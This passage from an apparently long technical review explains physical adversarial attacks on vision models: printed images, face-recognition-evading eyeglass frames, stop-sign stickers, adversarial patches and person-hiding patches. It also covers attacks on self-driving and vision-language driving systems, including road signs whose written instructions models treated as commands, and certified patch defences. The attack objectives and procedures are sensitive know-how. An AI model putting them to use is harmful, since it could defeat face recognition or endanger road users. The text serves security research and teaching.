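4. Use the QR codes to straighten the photograph and crop out each image automatically.
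5. Classify the crops with Inception v3, the network that the attacks had targeted.

They did this with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack and size limit. They then repeated it with 102 images for which the attack had already worked on the file, with the network at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly once they had been through the printer and camera:

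| Attack | Limit of 2 levels, random images | Limit of 2 levels, selected images | Limit of 16 levels, random images | Limit of 16 levels, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 49.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 80.8% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 82.1% | 93.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Larger perturbations generally survived being photographed better than smaller ones, and FGSM perturbations survived best. With a limit of 16 levels, the network correctly classified 79.8% of the photographed originals but only 36.4% of the photographed FGSM images. The FGSM figure was almost the same when the network was given the image files directly.

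Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which break more easily because they depend on exact combinations of pixel values. The iterative attacks survived less often on the selected images, which supports this explanation and suggests that the attacks had relied on such fragile combinations to make the network so confident.

The researchers applied simulated distortions to 1,000 images to separate the causes. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% of the examples made with iterative methods.

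The printed images also fooled a phone app that used a different model, though Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this on only a few pictures. The camera's position was the bigger limitation. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the images seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in distance, angle and lighting.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with an attack that accounts for the printer and camera. The attack computes the loss on the distorted image, then calculates the gradient as if there had been no distortion. With limits of 2 to 16 levels, it often reduced accuracy to zero, although the test used only six images. The same perturbations worked poorly as digital files because the attack had fitted them to the images the camera would produce.

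### Eyeglass frames against face recognition

Sharif and colleagues took the opposite approach from Kurakin's group. They changed only a small part of the picture, a pair of eyeglass frames covering about 6.5% of it, but could change that part as much as they liked. They designed the frames to survive printing and small movements of the head. To impersonate a person $t$, the attacker looks for the frame colours $r$ that solve

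$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} L(x + r, t) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

$X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, and $L(x+r,t)$ is the softmax loss with $t$ as the correct answer. Summing over many photographs favours colours that work for more than one pose. To dodge recognition, the attacker instead maximises the loss for their own identity. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the two other terms.

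The first of these, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A smooth pattern scores low. Cameras capture smooth patterns more reliably than abrupt changes from one pixel to the next, and smooth patterns look more natural on a pair of glasses.

The second is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour $\hat p$ and a set $P$ of colours that the printer can produce, it is

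$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} \lvert \hat p - p \rvert$$

and the score of the whole frame is the sum over its pixels. Suppose a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.2 would score 0, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a pixel of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Sharif and colleagues found the real printer's range by printing a colour palette and photographing it, then reduced the result to 30 representative colours. They also corrected for the printer's errors by requesting whichever colour would come out closest to the one they wanted.

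The researchers started with eyeglass frames of a single colour and ran gradient descent for up to 300 steps. At each step, the program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that they would still work if they moved slightly. The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents each and stuck them onto real glasses.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They attacked two networks that they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other to recognise 143. Dodging worked in 97% to 100% of the photographs, except that one wearer could not fool the smaller network at all with normal-sized frames, possibly because this person was the only one of the three to wear glasses in the training photographs. With larger frames, which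 covered 10% of the picture, this wearer succeeded 80% of the time.

Impersonation was less reliable. The researchers chose the targets at random, and also tested what would happen if the system rejected answers below a confidence threshold, as a real one might:

| Network | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
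| 10 people | B | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

All of these attacks used the network's gradients. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose weights they could not see. They succeeded for all four pairs of people they tried, with an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. For this attack they edited image files instead of printing the glasses. They also did not test whether bystanders would notice the brightly patterned frames.

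### The problem of a moving camera

In both experiments, the camera stayed at roughly one distance and angle, but a car's distance and angle to a sign change as it drives. Lu, Sibai and colleagues therefore tested printed stop signs against YOLO, an object detector, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, whereas a detector finds each object in a scene, draws a box around it and labels it.

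At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered printed signs but only 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%. The attack had almost no effect at that distance, but YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs, which left little room for detection to get worse. Distance did not weaken every attack. Signs altered with FGSM to fool a traffic-sign classifier worked better at 1.5 metres, where the classifier recognised 7% of them, compared with 30% of unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues thought this was because the pattern was coarser.

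They also drove a car towards a real stop sign covered with printed versions. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise treated altered and unaltered signs much alike. They argued that a car sees a sign from many positions, so it could take a majority vote over the frames. But they had not designed their attacks to work from different viewpoints. They asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

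### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question for classifiers. A standard targeted attack looks for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that maximises $\log P(c \mid x')$, the log-probability of a chosen wrong class $c$. A camera does not deliver $x'$, though. It delivers some transformed version $t(x')$, and the attacker does not know in advance which one. The attacker can choose a distribution $T$ of likely transformations and optimise the average result:

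$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

This is called expectation over transformation. The second term limits how different the altered object looks from the original when both undergo the same transformation. Athalye and colleagues measured this difference, $d$, in a colour space designed so that distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

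There are infinitely many angles and lighting conditions, so nobody can compute the average exactly. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a random sample gives an estimate of it. At each step, the attacker draws transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and, for the first term, computes

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log P(c \mid t_i(x'))$$

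The chain rule carries each gradient back through its transformation. For a solid object, $x'$ is the texture (the colour pattern on its surface), and $t$ produces a picture of the object from one viewpoint. For a fixed viewpoint and lighting, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so $t(x') = Mx' + b$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the texture is $M^\top g$. Multiplying by $M^\top$ passes each pixel's gradient back to the texture colours that the pixel shows, using the same weights. The attacker computes a new $M$ and $b$ for every viewpoint.

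Averaging gradients changes the attack on, for example, a linear classifier that reads four pixels in a row with weights (2, −1, 2, −1). Half the time the camera is off by one pixel, which moves each value one place to the right, with the last value wrapping around to the front. An attacker who wants to lower the score and ignores the camera changes the pixels by (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). This lowers the score by 0.6 when the camera is aligned but raises it by 0.6 when it is not. The gradients in the two cases are (2, −1, 2, −1) and (−1, 2, −1, 2), which average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An attacker who follows the average darkens all four pixels by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.2 in both cases. Lowering it by 0.6 would require darkening them by 0.3. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

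They first tested the method in simulation, using Inception v3 and randomly chosen target classes. On 1,000 ordinary images with random rotation, scaling, shifting, noise and changes in brightness, the network gave the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 textures on simulated solid objects, the average was 83.4%, and the rate varied much more among textures than it had among images.

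Athalye and colleagues then made two objects, a turtle and a baseball, with a colour 3D printer. The transformations for these included any rotation, brightness from half to double, and errors in each colour channel to allow for the printer's inaccuracy. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31, and was right in 10. Unaltered prints of the two objects did not fool the network in any photograph.

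Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a practical concern for real systems. They tested two physical objects on one classifier whose weights they knew, but the results disproved the idea that a change of viewpoint always destroys an adversarial example. Brown and colleagues soon used the method to make a printed patch that works in many different scenes.

### Stickers on a stop sign

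The other answer to the viewpoint problem used real photographs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs, where the attacker can change the sign but not the background. Their objective was

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

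$M_x$ is a mask, with ones where the attacker may put a sticker and zeros everywhere else. The first term limits the size of the perturbation, and the second is Sharif's non-printability score. The third is the average loss $J$ for the target class $y^*$ over pictures $x_i$ of the sign. These included both photographs from different distances and angles and versions with simulated changes, because Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone might miss some physical effects. $T_i$ matches the sticker's position and slant to the sign's in each picture.

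The researchers chose where to put the stickers in two stages. First they optimised a perturbation that could cover the whole sign, using an L1 penalty to concentrate it in the most vulnerable areas. Then they drew a mask shaped like graffiti or abstract art over those areas and optimised again.

The researchers trained two small classifiers and tested them on a stop sign from 15 positions, at various angles and between 5 and 40 feet away. A printed poster covering the whole sign made the first classifier answer "Speed Limit 45" from every position. Black and white stickers in the style of abstract art did the same, while stickers shaped like the words "love" and "hate" worked from 10 of the 15 positions. Art stickers made for the second classifier caused it to answer "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of the 15.

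For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. The poster fooled the first classifier in 100% of these frames, and the art stickers fooled it in 84.8%. The stickers made for the second classifier fooled it in 87.5%. However, they had first cropped each frame by hand so that it showed little except the sign.

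### Detectors and the dispute over cropping

Lu's group replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's pictures and videos. Both detected every altered sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that the hand-cropping had made the attack much easier. Cropping tightly around the sign and resizing the result to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern's position within them varies, and the detector also uses the surroundings. They added that no car needs to classify neatly cropped signs, so an attack on such a classifier poses no particular threat.

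Eykholt and colleagues later tested the art stickers with random crops that contained most or all of the sign. The first classifier gave the target answer 70% of the time and some wrong answer 90% of the time. The second gave the target answer 60% of the time and was always wrong. The attack therefore depended partly on accurate cropping. The test did not show that the stickers could fool a detector.

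That evidence came within months, partly from the sceptics. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that physical objects could fool both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the perturbations had to be large. Eykholt's group extended its method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), using posters and stickers to make a detector miss a stop sign and other stickers to make it detect one where there was none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes another successful attack on Faster R-CNN, but acknowledges that people would probably notice the altered signs while still recognising them as stop signs.

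Lu and colleagues were therefore right that the first stickers did not fool detectors, but detectors could still be fooled. It is unclear whether anyone would bother with such an attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

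### Tests on commercial cars

A detector is only one part of a car's driving system, so tests on complete cars are more informative. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had shown for the first time that multicoloured stickers on road signs could confuse self-driving vehicles. But in the researchers' tests, some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems but did not work across systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

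One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep the locations of detected signs in memory. If one detection is enough to store a stop sign, an attack that hides the sign has to work continuously as the car approaches, which is a stricter requirement than the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had imagined. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist, because a brief false detection can persist.

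Attacks of this second kind have worked well against commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an AI image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but are classified as road signs by sign-recognition systems. In tests with two types of sign, the pictures fooled the systems of two leading car brands 97% of the time. Ma and colleagues report that older attacks, which optimise individual pixels, tend to fit the surrogate model too closely to transfer well to commercial systems. They tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where their pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

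Other tests from 2026 used separate models, simulations or small vehicles instead of commercial cars. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers used Eykholt's method to print two bars for a real "Speed Limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances, up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Versions with a new defence were right in 12, but the attack had not been adapted to that defence. *Off the Rails* tested printed-style patches on systems that plan a car's path directly from camera images. In simulation, the patches raised one planner's rate of dangerously close approaches from 4.9% to 22.8% but hardly affected another planner.

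Some newer driving systems can also read text, which lets attackers manipulate them without using gradients. In tests described in heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*, researchers put up signs with written instructions, and the AI models treated the text as commands. The signs worked up to 95% of the time in simulations and on model vehicles, but success varied greatly between AI models.

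## The adversarial patch

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a conspicuous printed sticker that makes a classifier report a class chosen in advance, such as "toaster", when placed next to any object. The attacker does not try to hide the sticker and does not know what scene it will appear in. By contrast, Athalye's turtle and Eykholt's stop-sign stickers were each made for one object, and each attack tried to keep that object looking like itself.

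One person can train a patch and publish it, and anyone with a printer can then use it without computing a gradient. Brown and colleagues argued that the patch's visibility would often not matter, because many systems run without a person checking every picture, and people who notice the sticker may take it for art.

### One perturbation for many images

Most of the gradient attacks on image files compute a new perturbation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one perturbation could work on nearly all of them. They looked for a single $v$ that is small and changes the network's answer $k(x)$ on most images:

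$$\lVert v \rVert \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which it may fail. The algorithm builds $v$ up one image at a time:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of training images.
2. Add $v$ to the next image. If the network's answer changes, move on.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra change that would alter the answer, and add that to $v$.
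4. If $v$ is now too large, project it back to the limit.
5. Go through the images again until $v$ works on the desired share of them.

With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 brightness levels, this produced perturbations that changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the perturbation still changed GoogLeNet's answer on more than 30% of images. The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one built on VGG-19 changed the answers of the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images, although the rate for some other pairs was only about 40%. These figures include changed answers on images that the network had already misclassified.

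The attacker does not choose which classes the network assigns to the altered images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most of these images were assigned to a few "dominant" classes, and suspected that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Further training on perturbed images helped only a little. After one network was trained this way, a new perturbation computed against it still changed the labels of 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

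A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, so an attacker has to edit the file or get access to the camera. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) later used the camera in *Adversarial camera stickers*. They put a mostly transparent sticker with a few small dots over the lens, and the dots appeared as faint blurs in every picture. Each sticker targeted one kind of object. One sticker, for example, usually made a network classify a computer keyboard as a mouse. Across five such pairs of classes, the network gave the chosen wrong answer about half the time.

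The patch changes only one region of the scene, so the attacker needs no access to the camera, but the attacker can change that region by any amount. Brown and colleagues also set a stricter requirement than Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had. The patch had to make the classifier output one chosen class, wherever the patch appeared in the picture.

### Training a patch

The method rests on an operator, $A(p, x, l, t)$, which rotates and rescales the patch $p$ according to a transformation $t$ and pastes it over the image $x$ at location $l$. If $m$ is a mask with ones where the patch lands and zeros elsewhere, the result is

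$$A(p, x, l, t) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot t(p)$$

with $t(p)$ moved to location $l$. Inside the mask, nothing of the original picture remains. The attacker then looks for the patch that makes the chosen class $c$ as probable as possible on average:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(c \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

This is expectation over transformation, the method behind the printed turtle, except that the average also runs over the images $x$, so the patch cannot depend on any particular background. At each training step, the attacker pastes the current patch into a random batch of photographs, with a different rotation, size and location in each, and adjusts the patch's pixels slightly in the direction that raises the average log-probability of "toaster".

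Researchers usually give a patch's size as a share of the picture's area, which can make the patch sound smaller than it looks. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a square patch that covers 10% of the area is about 71 pixels wide, almost a third of the picture's width. One that covers 1% is about 22 pixels wide.

### The toaster tests

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four ways of getting a picture classified as a toaster:

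- a patch trained on all five networks together and tested on the same five;
- a patch trained and tested on a single network;
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth, which played no part in the training;
- an ordinary photograph of a toaster, as a control.

Brown and colleagues pasted patches of each size at random places into 400 test images and plotted the success rate against patch size. The trained patches did far better than the photograph of a toaster, so the networks were not simply recognising a picture of the target class. But a patch that has to work on an unseen network, in any image and at any location, must be much larger than a perturbation made for one image. Brown and colleagues contrasted their patch with an attack that fools a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel, 0.1% of the picture, where any wrong answer counts as a success.

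In a later test, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, added a toaster patch to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 55.0%. A classifier that used the same network's features but compared each picture with its nearest neighbours in the training set did slightly better, at 59.3%.

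Brown and colleagues also tried to disguise the patch by training one version to stay close to a tie-dye pattern and shaping it like a peace sign. This version kept much of its ability to fool the networks.

In the researchers' best-known demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, however, because VGG16 was one of the five networks they had used to train the patch. They advised readers printing their own copy to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

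The evidence for a physical attack on an unknown classifier was weaker. "Adversarial Patch" reports that the printed patch fooled Demitasse, another company's image-recognition app, only when it filled a large part of the picture. The paper suggests that this might be because the colours had not been adapted to the printer, as Sharif's group had done for the eyeglass frames. The tests therefore support the claim that a patch can work in many scenes more strongly than the claim that it can work on any classifier.

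### Is the patch just a very striking toaster?

Brown and colleagues explained the attack by how ImageNet classification works. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which item is the most salient, or prominent. The patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object.

A small region can do this if its features are strong enough, because ResNet-50 divides a picture into a grid of 7 × 7 positions and averages the features from all 49 before it computes the class scores. Suppose a banana fills 20 positions, each of which adds 12 to the total for "banana", and a patch fills 5, each of which adds 80 to the total for "toaster". The averages are 240/49 = 4.9 for "banana" and 400/49 = 8.2 for "toaster". The banana still contributes to the scores, but the network outputs "toaster" because that class has the highest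 score.

Brown and colleagues themselves made a prediction that follows from this explanation. An object detector should report a toaster where the patch is and still find everything else, because it labels each object separately. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) showed an example in which Faster R-CNN still recognised all the other objects with the toaster patch in the image. This fits the prediction, but it also fits the simpler account that a patch trained on classifiers does not transfer to detectors. The detector did not appear to react to the patch at all, and toasters were not among the 20 kinds of object that the detectors in the paper's main experiments could recognise.

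Patches trained on detectors behave differently. Liu and colleagues trained a patch to make the detector treat it as the only object in the picture. They measured the effect using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding and correctly labelling objects and penalises false alarms. A 20 × 20 pixel patch in the corner of each picture lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 75.1 to 0.98.

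Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out a serious flaw in that result. Liu and colleagues had not kept the patch's pixel values within the range that a picture can contain, so nobody could have printed or displayed it. With that limit in place, the same method lowered the score of another detector, YOLOv3, only from 40.9 to 26.8. Lee and Kolter then changed the objective, using projected gradient descent to raise the detector's loss on the real objects without trying to make it detect anything in particular in the patch. The score fell to 7.2. Their patch covered 4% to 8% of the picture and could be anywhere in it.

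A copy printed on ordinary paper also suppressed detections in live webcam video, including detections of some objects it did not touch. The effect weakened with distance, and the patch could not hide objects detected with high enough confidence. Lee and Kolter accepted that the original attack worked to some extent by adding a "deep net toaster" that overrides the other classes. But the prediction that other objects would be unaffected does not hold for patches trained against detectors.

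### Hiding people

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch that hides a person from the detector YOLOv2. The person holds the patch in front of their body, printed on a board about 40 cm square. This is harder than attacking a stop sign because people differ in clothing, posture and size.

YOLOv2 gives every candidate box an objectness score, for how likely it is to contain any object at all, and a score for each class. Thys and colleagues ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch onto the centre of each person it found, and varied the patch's angle, size, brightness and contrast. They then minimised

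$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The first two terms penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, as they did for the eyeglass frames. $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the picture. The researchers also tried replacing $L_{obj}$ with the score for "person" and with the product of the two scores. The table gives the share of people that the detector still found in test photographs with a pasted patch.

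| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Trained to lower both scores | 39.31% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first figure is 100% by definition, because the correct answers were the detector's own output. Based on the noise patch, covering part of a person accounts for about 13 percentage points of the drop.

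Salience may describe what works on a classifier that must choose one label, but these results show that it does not explain patches in general. When the objective included the class score, one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector's score for "teddy bear" seemed to overpower its score for "person", much like the toaster effect. But the most successful patch made the detector less likely to detect any object there, rather than adding a striking one.

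Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch and found that it generally worked when it was in the right position. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

### A defence with a proof

A patch can affect how a network recognises distant objects because each internal value, or feature, in a deep network depends on a large part of the picture, called its receptive field. *PatchGuard* (2020) notes that ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than a typical input image. Even a small patch can therefore affect most of the network's features. PatchGuard uses networks with small receptive fields, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features, and then masks suspicious ones before combining the rest. But these networks are less accurate, and the best defences of this type classified only about 55% of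 ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, moved the masking from the features to the picture itself, which allows the defender to use any classifier. The defender does not know where the patch is, but assumes a maximum size. For a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, the defence uses 36 square masks in a 6 × 6 grid, each 64 pixels wide. The masks overlap enough for at least one of them to cover the patch completely, wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

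1. Classify the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify the results.
3. If every second mask gives that same answer again, return it. Otherwise discard it.
4. If no minority answer survives, return the majority answer.

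The guarantee applies to any picture that, before an attack, the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such a picture, at least one first mask covers the patch and gives the right answer, so the answers cannot all agree on a wrong class. A wrong minority answer must come from a mask that left some of the patch visible. One of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right answer, so the defence discards the wrong one. If the majority is wrong, the minority includes a right answer from a mask that covers the patch. No second mask can change that answer, so the defence returns it. The proof holds whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows the classifier and the defence completely.

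With a vision transformer, the defended system labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the transformer alone. It certified 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the area, more than twice the 26.0% of the best earlier defence. The defence took about 0.67 seconds per picture, whereas some earlier defences took between 0.01 and 0.05 seconds. Using fewer masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered the certified share to 44.3%.

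The guarantee also depends on the assumed size and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of a sample of 500 images against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. The guarantee does not hold if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. Certification also requires the correct label, so it can measure how many test pictures are safe but cannot confirm that the classifier's answer for a new picture is right.

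Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that a newer defence, *CertMask*, certifies 75.5% of ImageNet pictures with only one round of masks, where PatchCleanser certifies 62.1%. They prove that at least $k$ masks cover any possible patch. If the classifier's answers under the different masks disagree, the defence returns a class that occurs exactly $k$ times, or the majority answer if no class does. But if a patch lets the right answer through under one extra mask, that answer occurs $k + 1$ times, and a wrong majority can win. The theorems do not exclude this, so the higher figure does not represent the same guarantee as PatchCleanser's. By the formula in the paper, the settings for this patch size also require more than a thousand masks, so a single round may not save any time.

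### Traffic signs

Masking works well when a picture contains plenty of evidence for the right answer, as most photographs of animals do. But speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, which one mask can hide. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. With one of these classifiers, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

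They then trained the classifiers on signs with pairs of masks over them, especially over the centre. They did not change the defence or its proof. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 test pictures.

| | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct under attack, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
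| Correct under attack, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The defence slightly reduced the normally trained network's accuracy under attack. Training with masks solved much of the problem, but four in ten signs still had no certificate, and checking one picture required 666 runs of the classifier. The researchers tested only digital patches optimised against the undefended classifier.

Some attacks on signs do not need an optimised pattern. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, searched for a single position where a plain black or white rectangle made a small classifier misclassify a stop, a yield and a merge sign. They almost always found one, and the most common wrong label was "pedestrian crossing". But the most effective black rectangle was 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions, so it probably worked partly by hiding the sign. They tested this on only three pictures,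 which they edited digitally.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for the UC Irvine tests on commercial cars. The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models, using published patch attacks built on surrogate models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. The researchers had no access to the cars' own recognition models, so the low rate does not show that the cars are safe from patches in general.

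### Vision-language models

Newer driving systems may use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and describes in words what the car should do. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues attacked three such models in a driving simulator (*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, 2026). A patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. Another, on a billboard beside a motorway, was meant to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

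The researchers estimated the gradient from the model's replies, without using the model's own gradients. At each step, they tried 20 random changes to the patch and the opposite of each, and measured how close the reply came to a target sentence, such as one telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. They used the differences between these measurements to estimate the gradient. The finished patch took 150 steps and about 6,000 queries. With it, the models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, while without the attack they recommended inappropriate actions in 3.8% to 6.3%. The failures lasted for six to eight consecutive frames on average, so ignoring a single odd frame would not have prevented them.

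Fernandez and colleagues optimised each of these patches for a single simulated location and allowed for only small changes in position, brightness and contrast, whereas Brown's patches had to work in any scene. Making one patch work everywhere appears to be difficult with vision-language models. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), patches shared by all images and prompts were much less successful than patches made for individual images with the same perturbation budget, because the regions to which a model is most sensitive differ between images.

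## Poisoning a support vector machine by following a gradient

An attacker designing an adversarial patch can hold the classifier's weights fixed while adjusting the pixels, but every change to a poisoned training point also changes the weights. The attacker therefore has to know how moving that point changes the trained classifier in order to follow a gradient.

A nearest-mean classifier shows the problem in one dimension. It averages the training points of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the closer average. Suppose the negative points lie at −3, −2 and −1, and the positive points at 1, 2 and 3. The averages are −2 and 2, so the boundary is at 0. The attacker now adds one poison at $x$ with the label "negative". The negative average becomes $(x-6)/4$, and the boundary moves to

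$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-6}{4} + 2\right) = \frac{x+2}{8}$$

With the poison at $x = 10$, the boundary is at 1.5 and the classifier misclassifies the positive point at 1. Moving the poison one unit further moves the boundary by another 1/8.

Most classifiers have no such formula for the boundary, but the attacker can find the slope without one. The negative average $m$ is the number at which the deviations cancel:

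$$(m+3) + (m+2) + (m+1) + (m-x) = 0$$

If the poison moves by a small amount $dx$, the average moves by an amount $dm$ and must still satisfy the same equation, so $4\,dm - dx = 0$ and $dm = dx/4$. The boundary moves half as far, which gives 1/8 again. This method, implicit differentiation, needs only a condition that every trained solution satisfies.

### Differentiating the conditions for a trained SVM

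In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) applied implicit differentiation to the SVM. Earlier poisoning attacks, such as those on spam filters, had targeted simpler models. Biggio recalled that the group chose SVMs because they were popular and theoretically well understood (AIhub, *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced*, 2022). According to the same article, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave the paper its 2022 Test of Time award, and the committee credited it with starting the thorough investigation of poisoning.

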